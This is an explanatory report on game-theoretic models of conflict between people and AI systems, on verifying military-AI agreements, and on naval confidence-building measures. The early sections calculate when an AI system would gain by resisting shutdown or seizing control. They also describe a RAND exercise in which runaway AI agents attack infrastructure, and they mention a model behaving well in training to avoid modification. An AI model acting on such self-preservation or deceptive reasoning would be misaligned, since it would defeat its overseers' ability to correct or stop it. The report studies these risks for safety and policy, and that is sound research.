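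In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. Both sides have a reason to keep the peace because war would end the trade. The AI system's assurance is that people have a self-interested reason to spare it in future, which does not depend on their goodwill.

Retirement is a serious problem for this argument. Companies regularly replace their models, and a system that expected to be replaced before it had made 1,667 trades would gain more by attacking. A known final date makes the problem worse, because either side might attack just before it, when there are no later trades to lose, and the other, expecting this, might attack earlier. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful result requires a game with no fixed end.

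They also leave out discounting and suggest that including it would usually just mean more trades. But if each trade counts for a little less than the one before, the total approaches a ceiling. If each trade is worth 3 before discounting, that ceiling is above 5,000 only when each trade counts for more than 99.94% as much as the one before. This could hold if trades were frequent, but not if the system had little interest in the future.

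When trade works, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but attacking is still the best response to an expected attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should keep the peace if it sees at least a 50% chance that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AI systems legal rights would create some of the necessary trust, partly because it would be a costly signal.

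### What would resistance be worth to the system?

Denis Saklakov examines the same choice from the AI system's side. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines a system that earns a reward of 1 in every period while it runs. Let *s* be the chance in each period that people shut it down although it has cooperated, and let *d* be its discount factor. Cooperation is worth

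1 / (1 − *d*(1 − *s*))

The system can instead seize control at a one-off cost of *c*, lose that period's reward and then run for ever. This is worth

*d* / (1 − *d*) − *c*

If *d* is 0.99 and *s* is 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 and taking control is worth 99 − *c*, so the system would resist at any cost below 48.75. A less patient system, with *d* at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, would resist only if the cost was below about 3.7. A very short-sighted system, with *d* at 0.5, would not resist even a 50% chance of shutdown.

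Shutdown gives the system a motive to resist here because it can happen even if the system has done nothing wrong. If people cut that risk from 1% to 0.1%, the patient system would resist only if it lost less than about 8 by doing so. If they never shut down a cooperating system, it would not resist even if it lost nothing by resisting. A switch used only against misbehaviour therefore gives this system no motive to fight, provided that it believes the promise. The threat "stop or I shoot" includes the same kind of assurance, that someone who stops will not be shot.

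Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If it can fail, and failure leaves the system with nothing, the result changes. With *d* at 0.99 and *s* at 1%, even an attempt that uses no resources is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 51%. A strong, well-protected switch can lower that chance. Readiness to shut a system down can therefore make resistance less likely, but frequently using the switch on cooperating systems makes resistance more likely.

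Suspicion can still undo this arrangement. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop in which people who suspect that a system wants control prepare to shut it down, which gives the system more reason to avoid shutdown. Models of shutdown explain this loop, but they commonly treat the chance of shutdown as an assumption or as the result of near-term dealings between people and the system. Saklakov's formula treats it as an assumption, although he notes that a system expecting an attack would have a stronger reason to fight.

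Saklakov adds a game in which people can trust the system or shut it down first. If the system would lose nothing by fighting, people who know this will not trust it, and peace breaks down. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible, but only if people can tell that it would lose. He argues that determining this for a complex system may take an impractical amount of computing. People might therefore shut down a harmless system by mistake. That would waste a useful tool but would not start a war, since a harmless system would not fight back.

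### A system with nothing to fight about

Many AI safety researchers would rather remove the conflict than manage it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for doing so. People must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither prevent them from doing so nor force them to do it, and it must otherwise do its job well. The rule against forcing a shutdown matters because a system that wanted to be off might cause an accident so that people would shut it down.

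One way to avoid a conflict is to make the system uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to them. Going ahead is worth 0 on average, but letting a well-informed person stop the plan if it is bad raises the average to 5. A system whose only goal is to help would then have reason to keep its off switch, because the person holding it has information the system lacks. This reason weakens if the system becomes confident in its own estimates or judges the person to be badly informed.

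Such a system might understand the switch and be able to disable it, yet have no reason to. Readiness to shut it down would be no more hostile than an escalator's stop button. Saklakov reaches a similar result by giving a well-designed system an enormous penalty for seizing control. But his theorem is true almost by definition, and the hard part is building a system with that penalty. Salib and Goldstein doubt that present training methods will succeed as systems become more capable, and they propose giving AI systems legal rights as a fallback if training fails.

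Those rights also create risks. A system that owns property can save money to fund a conflict as well as to buy computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would make their other rights conditional on not becoming more dangerous to people. They also argue that wealth alone need not lead to war, because the incentive to fight depends on whether victory would be worth more than continued trade. But wealth can raise the chance of victory, and to enforce the conditions on these rights, people would need to notice the danger before the system was strong enough to ignore them.

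The rights would also have to limit when people could shut a system down, because a contract offers the system little assurance if its owner can delete it at any time. The rights make sense if the system is hard to control anyway. If the off switch works and training has removed the conflict, people would be giving up some safety unnecessarily.

### How equal do the two sides have to be?

States bargain because each can hurt the other. Goldstein and Salib both restrict their arguments to AI systems of roughly human power, since people can turn off a much weaker system and a vastly stronger one would have no need to bargain. The comparison with states therefore applies only to systems between these extremes, a range that Salib and Goldstein expect to be wide. They place current systems below it.

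Weak systems can still be hard to stop for more ordinary reasons. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, those involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry one out. An agent may run on several companies' computers, so stopping it in one place can leave it working elsewhere. People need better ways to stop the system in such cases, where there is no hostile party to reassure.

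### When nobody knows who is attacking

RAND tested how Americans might respond to a runaway AI system in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. It ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

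The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible, and the responses that they favoured depended on whom they suspected:

- If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China.
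- If it was a runaway AI system, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening cyberdefences and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Players asked for ways to strike back, ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. They also wanted to understand the agents' motives well enough to communicate with them. Nobody knew what the agents wanted, so the players could not tell which threat might deter them or which promise might reassure them.

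Four discussions of an invented crisis cannot predict what a real government would do, but they show a danger that the two-player games leave out. A government may mistake a conflict with an AI system for one with another state. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for such an emergency, and some wanted rules of engagement for AI agents. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players in similar exercises who had no agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis spent time debating what they faced instead of responding.

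The attack on Hugging Face raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The company stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. But a government could not safely retaliate against another country without first knowing the source of an attack.

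## Can limits on military AI be verified?

An agreement on military AI could set rules on how many armed drones a state owns, whether its weapons can attack without a human, how it uses them in battle, or how much computing power it uses to train AI. Inspectors can count drones, and satellites can spot large data centres. But nobody has a good way to tell whether a parked drone could choose its own targets.

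### Why a weapon's software is so hard to check

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. They pointed out that a ban on every uncrewed armed vehicle would be simple to inspect, because most such vehicles have no room for a crew. An aircraft's armament also shows on the outside, as bomb bays or mounting points under the wings. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, accepts that it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

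A narrower ban would let states keep those drones as long as a person controls every attack. The same aircraft could then be legal or illegal depending on its software. An air force might, very unusually, let an inspector read a drone's control software, and she might find that the drone cannot fire until an operator sends a command. But a technician could upload a version without that requirement the next day, making her finding out of date. Altmann therefore calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. For the same reason, accepting inspection would be a poor costly signal.

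Inspectors could still look for indirect evidence. Gubrud and Altmann expected that effective autonomous weapons would need large testing programmes, which are hard to hide. This argument is weaker than it was in 2013, because armed forces can now gain experience in Ukraine and from defensive systems that the proposed ban would permit, such as the Phalanx gun. Behaviour in battle could also suggest autonomy, for example if a drone reacted faster than a person could, or a swarm split into more groups than any plausible number of operators could direct.

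AI that advises commanders is at least as hard to check. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, compare it with nuclear missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to verify whether an AI model would escalate a crisis disastrously. A model may also behave well during training to avoid being modified, then act differently in use.

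Fujimoto and Benz also discuss a discouraging precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system, partly because the same research serves both medicine and weapons. They think military AI will probably be harder to verify, since software is intangible and changes quickly.

### Recording who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann's way round the software problem is to check attacks after they have happened. Their scheme works as follows:

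1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station records what she saw, the commands she gave and a video of her hands on the controls. It also records who she and her commander are.
2. Her army keeps this record. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
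3. The box stores the hash with the time of the order and sends both to a second box on the weapon. That box separately logs when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks, which it chooses at random or because it has suspicions. It computes each hash again and compares it with the one it already holds.

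If the hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack. The order should also have an earlier timestamp than the shot, and the operator's hash should be in the weapon's box, which shows that the operator and the weapon were in contact. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its data back beforehand. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

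A matching hash does not show that the operator made a real decision, because someone who approves whatever the software proposes every few seconds would also produce matching hashes. A state could also keep unregistered drones without boxes, and Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Above all, the evidence arrives late, so the scheme could discourage autonomous attacks in a long war but would do little for a country that fears a surprise attack on its airfields.

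### Finding the computers

Training a very large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that somebody has to make, house and power. Inspectors therefore have more physical evidence to examine than they do with a drone's software.

Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, and records of electricity use can point to others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide chips under the sea, where inspectors would have to look for heat and noise. Satellite images also do not show whether the chips in a data centre are training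 a new model or answering customers' questions.

An inventory would follow each chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced designs, and three firms produce the special memory the chips need. Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and spies could find more.

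Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of enforcement do. As dangerous projects come to need less computing power, more buildings will be large enough to hide one. Yet the eight proposed agreements they compared focus more on controlling declared sites than on finding secret ones.

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, because developers may spread training across many sites. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

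Chips could help verify limits by reporting their location and keeping a log of their work. A chip can show roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay depends on the distance. But anyone who extracts the secret key that identifies a chip can make it appear to be somewhere else. Some existing chips could gain a tracking function through a software update, though *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that owners could decline to install it.

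Other devices would sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would capture all the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that inspectors could later compare it with what the owner declared. The gateway would not help inspectors find a group of chips that the owner has not declared.

On-site inspectors can count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, but it is harder to establish what the chips have been used for. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical trace, as *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes. Inspectors would need to rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer both sides trust and see whether the results agree.

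They could also make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to join others in training a large model.

People are the remaining source of evidence. A big AI project relies on many of them, including researchers, cooling technicians and suppliers. Whistleblowers and interviews could expose almost any kind of violation, even an illegal software update on a drone, but only if someone who knows about it reports it or lies badly when interviewed. A small, loyal team in a country that punishes informers might hide a violation for years.

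### What is ready now?

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state that cheated would have to evade all six. As of 2025, the three layers that rely on people were closest to ready. States could probably get round the three technical ones until engineers had done much more work.

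The MIRI report also concludes that inspections could start immediately, but that most of the methods it examines need years of research first. One exception is a secure processor that engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", though inspection is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

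Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, rate whether states could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | If states began in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
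| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The Oxford report and MIRI make different assumptions about access, which is why the Oxford report's "No" for data centres seems to contradict MIRI's claim that many agreements could be verifiable even if states needed them very soon. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that letting inspectors into data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and spies will use the same computers for secret work, so any check must protect those secrets. How soon states can verify limits on training therefore depends largely on how much they will let a rival see.

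Neither report gives much reason to expect that detailed rules on weapons could be verified. Harack and colleagues think the obstacle is partly political, because a weapon moves around and its owner has unusually strong reasons to keep its workings secret.

### When inspection helps an attacker

An inspector who can find hidden weapons can also find weaknesses in the inspected state's defenses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

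Suppose that a state gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *t*. The state expects no net gain from cheating if 20*t* is at least 30(1 − *t*), so *t* must be at least 0.6. But inspections also help the other side plan an attack. Attacking is worth 20 + 40*t* to that side and keeping the agreement is worth 50, so it will prefer to attack if *t* is above 0.75. The agreement can therefore work if *t* is between 0.6 and 0.75.

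Now suppose the inspected sites contain more secrets, so that attacking is worth 20 + 60*t*. The upper limit falls to 0.5, and no level of inspection works, because any inspection thorough enough to stop cheating would also make an attack worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies could easily detect a battleship that took years to build. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because factories that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. Drones are more like aircraft than battleships in this respect.

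Outsiders can badly misread why a state resists inspection, as they did with Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended, yet it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the office in charge of hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

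Limits on AI may be especially hard to verify. In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so mixed that checking one exposes secrets about the other. They reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A nuclear inspector can tour a power station without learning much about the country's conventional forces, but an inspector of AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

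Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on distinct hardware and separate networks. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their nuclear missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to adopt common standards that would separate military from civilian AI in a similar way. A state could still cheat by running military software on civilian machines. But a state that had publicly accepted the standards would face worse consequences for deception, as Iran did when it tried to hide nuclear work after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

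### Can a check keep secrets?

One way to ease the trade-off is to use a machine that reveals only whether a party is complying with the agreement. In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. For one missile factory, the negotiators settled on a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the permitted ones.

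Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose something similar for AI chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A secure processor would watch the data going to and from each chip and block any computation that broke the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. It would do this on the spot, without sending a report to anyone. If someone tampered with the processor, the chip would stop working. Several governments would have to approve any change to the rules.

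Cryptography offers another method, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government might use one to prove that its model met an agreed safety standard while keeping the model secret. As of 2025, such proofs needed so much computing power that they were practical only for narrow uses in AI.

These methods could largely avoid the trade-off inside declared data centres if both sides trust the devices. Trust may be hard to earn, because a processor that can block a rival's forbidden work might also let someone shut down the rival's permitted work. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering this risk by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

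Outside the declared sites, inspectors have to search for chips that lack a secure processor, because those chips send no reports. The search may take inspectors into military bases, where it could expose secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that improvements in monitoring technology can also improve espionage, so they do not always make agreements easier.

Gubrud and Altmann's records avoid most of this difficulty. The hashes reveal nothing about a battle, and the army hands over the details only when they no longer matter to the fighting. This delay makes the scheme tolerable to an army at war, but it also makes the scheme weak against surprise attack.

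### What should follow an alarm?

Suppose that 10% of states are cheating on an agreement, and that each year monitoring flags 80% of the states that cheat and mistakenly flags 5% of those that comply. Out of 1,000 states, it would flag 80 of the 100 that cheat and 45 of the 900 that comply, so 80 of the 125 flags, or 64%, would be correct.

A state that complies for ten years has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of setting off at least one false alarm.

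If every alarm triggers a strike, more than a third of the strikes will hit states that complied. A government that expects a 40% chance of attack within ten years, even if it complies, has little reason to believe the promise that compliance will keep it safe. It may hide its data centres or prepare to strike first, which would make monitoring harder and war more likely. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model, but they note that more frequent false alarms make agreements harder to sustain. MAIM faces the same difficulty, and its critics doubt that a state could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to sabotage.

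If an alarm triggers a consultation instead, a false alarm leads only to some awkward meetings and perhaps an extra inspection. Suppose this inspection has the same error rates as the original monitoring, and its errors are independent. When both indicate cheating, the chance that they are right rises from 64% to about 97%. A state that complies would have only about a 2.5% chance of failing both checks at some point in ten years. However, the two checks together would catch only 64% of cheaters in the first year, compared with 80% for monitoring alone, though they would catch 87% by the end of the second year if the cheating continued.

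The independence of sources matters a great deal. A satellite image and a technician's testimony probably count as two pieces of evidence, but reports from two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant count as only one.

As with missile warnings, alarms are less reliable when real cases are rarer. If only 1% of states cheat, just 14% of alarms are correct. When an agreement succeeds and few states cheat, its members therefore need to be more patient with alarms. A year without an alarm is also evidence that a state is complying. In the original example, it lowers the chance that the state is cheating from 10% to about 2%.

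Consultation takes time, and a cheating party could use the delay to finish what it was doing. A few weeks of talks would matter little in a dispute over the number of drones at a base, but they might be enough to complete a forbidden training run. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that could help. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is being used for, the owner switches the chips off and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off. If the alarm proves false, the owner can switch them on again, having lost some computing time.

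## How could confidence-building measures reduce the danger of autonomous weapons?

Confidence-building measures are mostly agreements made in advance about whom to call and what to tell each other, so that both sides can consult faster. They can help where arms limits fail, because each side keeps its weapons and most of the rules concern things the other side can see. For example, a rival can measure how close a drone boat comes, even though it cannot tell from outside whether the boat is steering itself.

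*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, lists four types of confidence-building measure. States can share information, admit inspectors or observers, agree on "rules of the road" for forces that meet, or limit the readiness and operations of their forces. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a complete ban on military AI is probably out of reach, but they think narrower limits may be possible.

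When a state announces a missile test in advance, its rival does not have to guess what the launch means, and any launch without notice looks more suspicious. Agreed distances between ships work in a similar way. Captains who normally stay 500 metres apart know that a ship 50 metres away either has lost its steering or was brought that close deliberately, and they can use a hotline to find out which.

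### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet crews harassed each other through much of the 1960s. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making several close passes by the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board the bomber. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in 1972.

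*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes the agreement's rules. Ships must keep clear of each other and of the other side's formations. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics overhead.

Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea* (2009). The navies also have a code for communicating at sea, in which "UY2", for example, means that a ship is preparing to conduct missile exercises. Complaints go through naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review what went wrong. The agreement does not limit how many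 ships either side has or how it arms them.

Pedrozo reports that annual incidents fell from 100 to 40 within two years. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, but there were no serious incidents between them.

The fall does not by itself prove that the agreement worked. Nixon and Brezhnev were trying to improve relations in 1972, so both might have told their admirals to avoid confrontations anyway. Governments also tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, and better years often follow even without an agreement. The fall could also partly reflect fewer encounters. If the two navies had met 1,000 times in the year with 100 incidents but only 500 times in the year with 40, the share of encounters that went wrong would have fallen only from 10% to 8%.

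Better evidence comes from the early 1980s, when US-Soviet relations were terrible. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the annual meeting in Moscow. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer objected, arguing that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress and that a postponement would let the Soviets accuse the United States of a breach. The Americans attended but declined the lavish outings, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

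In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. This evidence links specific complaints to specific changes in behavior at a time when détente could not explain the changes, though Lehman had some reason to praise his own service's diplomacy.

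The agreement also failed at times. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether the Americans could sail close to the Soviet coast. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, distinguish technical incidents, such as risky manoeuvres at speed, from political ones, in which a state uses an encounter to contest the law. Rules of seamanship can prevent technical incidents, but they give a captain no reason to hold back if his government has ordered the confrontation.

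American and Russian delegations were still meeting annually in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed and collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed.

### Why China has been a harder case

The United States and China set up naval consultations in 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. That year both also joined the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which officers from more than 20 navies approved. The code is not binding, and Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes an official who told reporters that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble".

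American officers later credited these agreements with preventing any repeat of the worst encounters of 2013 and 2014, according to MarineLink. But American and Chinese warships have since come within 40 metres of each other, and their aircraft within six metres. Anthony and colleagues note that agreements modelled on the 1972 agreement have multiplied, and that incidents also seem to have become more common. More navies now meet more often, so the apparent rise in incidents doesn't show that the agreements are useless.

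Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain, opposed a US-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. He thought it would flatter the Chinese navy, but his more serious objection was that it would not apply to most of the ships involved. Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it. The agreement would also not cover fishing boats that double as a maritime militia. Satellite images showed 216 of them around the Spratly Islands in April 2022.

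Uncrewed boats could widen this gap. Contractors already operate some for the US Navy, and Thomas Shugart writes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that a rival cannot readily verify whether a boat belongs to a state or a company. An agreement that covers only navies would let a government use a nominally commercial drone boat for actions forbidden to its warships.

Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their border in 2020, but the soldiers mostly followed the rule against using guns and fought with fists and clubs instead, which probably saved lives. An armed drone has a less lethal option only if its designers build one in, such as the ability to block another craft's path.

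### Notice and observation on land

The Vienna Document applies similar ideas to armies in Europe. The states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. The OSCE's *Key documents* explains that these states exchange military data every year, announce major activities in advance and let others observe them. The data cover the organisation, manpower and main weapons of their forces, and a state must also report any structural change that will last more than 21 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Unarmed inspectors can visit an area to find out what troops are doing there, or visit a unit to check the numbers its government reported, according to the German Federal Foreign Office.

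A state must normally give 42 days' notice of a large exercise. But it need not announce a "snap exercise", which tests whether troops can respond to sudden orders, until the exercise starts, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The exception is reasonable, because a test of readiness is pointless if everyone knows the date, but a government could also use it to assemble an invasion force without advance notice.

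In early 2022 Russia held large exercises in Belarus. Officials denied reports that the troops exceeded the Vienna Document's limits (The National Interest, *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*). Troops from those exercises then joined the invasion of Ukraine. Russia later withheld its military data for 2023, blaming Czech and Ukrainian refusals to share theirs, according to the news site Mamul.am. Graef (2025) describes the OSCE as still in an unprecedented crisis. Many other members still use the Vienna Document, which the German Federal Foreign Office cites as proof of its relevance, but they are mostly the countries with the least to fear from one another.

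*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in agreements to announce missile launches. Broad and intrusive systems often failed because their members shared too few security interests, while modest two-state agreements with clear definitions lasted.

Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should use the Vienna Document, the European model, as a starting point for confidence-building measures on military AI. They would have to change its criteria for when states must give notice of military activities. The document's 1986 forerunner required notice of activities with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and today's lower thresholds are still based mainly on numbers of soldiers and heavy weapons. A few hundred people could launch thousands of drones without reaching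 such a threshold.

### What the proposals for AI would disclose

Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney made the general case for such measures in a 2020 article in the journal *Orbis*, and Horowitz and Scharre later published a long list of possible measures. Their central proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would update the 1972 Incidents at Sea rules to cover autonomous systems. It could include notice of deployments in disputed areas, regular consultations and a hotline.

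One proposal is to adopt rules that punish whoever breaks them. For example, a country could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If every country did this, nobody would gain by starting. But rules for drones will probably fail if obeying them means losing the drone. The old law of prize failed for this reason in the First World War. It required a ship to stop and search merchant vessels before sinking them, but a submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink, so navies abandoned the rule.

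Shugart bases his proposals on what a rival can check about an uncrewed craft. The rival can see the craft's position, speed, lights and sometimes its weapons, and can compare its broadcasts with radar. The rival cannot readily tell whether the craft is under remote control, when it will shoot or whether it carries a nuclear weapon. Shugart therefore recommends that the United States first announce its own rules for visible behaviour, then seek small additions to its existing agreements with China. A fuller agreement would provide radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft and forbid both sides from blinding the craft's navigation sensors. It would also ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed craft, and this would be the only pledge that neither side could suspend at will.

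Ioana Puscas of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a broader study of such measures in 2024. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, draws on it to separate measures about capabilities, such as data exchanges, from measures about behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. Romansky thinks that exchanging information can be useful even without verification. She suggests that governments sort military AI by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems, and that a body supported by UNIDIR might eventually help with audits and testing standards. These steps could bring some order to discussions that have mostly produced general principles, but governments that rate their own weapons have a strong incentive to understate the risks.

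Each of these measures gives a dishonest state something to exploit:

| Measure | What a state discloses, and to whom | How a cheat could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Published testing standards | How it tests military AI, to everyone | Publish strict rules but exempt urgent projects, or copy a rival's methods to build better weapons |
| Talks between officers | Its worries and general doctrine, to its rival | Send people who listen and reveal nothing |
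| Notice of deployments | Where and when autonomous craft will operate, to nearby forces | Announce so many patrols that an attack could hide among them |
| Marking by lights, paint or radio | That a craft is uncrewed, and perhaps how autonomous it is, to anyone in range | Mark an autonomous craft as remotely piloted, or broadcast a false position |
| Rules for encounters | How its craft will normally behave, to all navies | Cut in front of a boat whose program makes it give way |
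| Hotline | Its account of an incident, to the rival's duty officer | Lie, or stall while its forces move |
| Off-limits areas | Where its autonomous craft will not go, to the other claimants | Fill the area with coastguard ships or fishing boats |
| Risk grades and audits | How it classifies and tests its systems, to other governments or an expert body | Submit only its safest systems |

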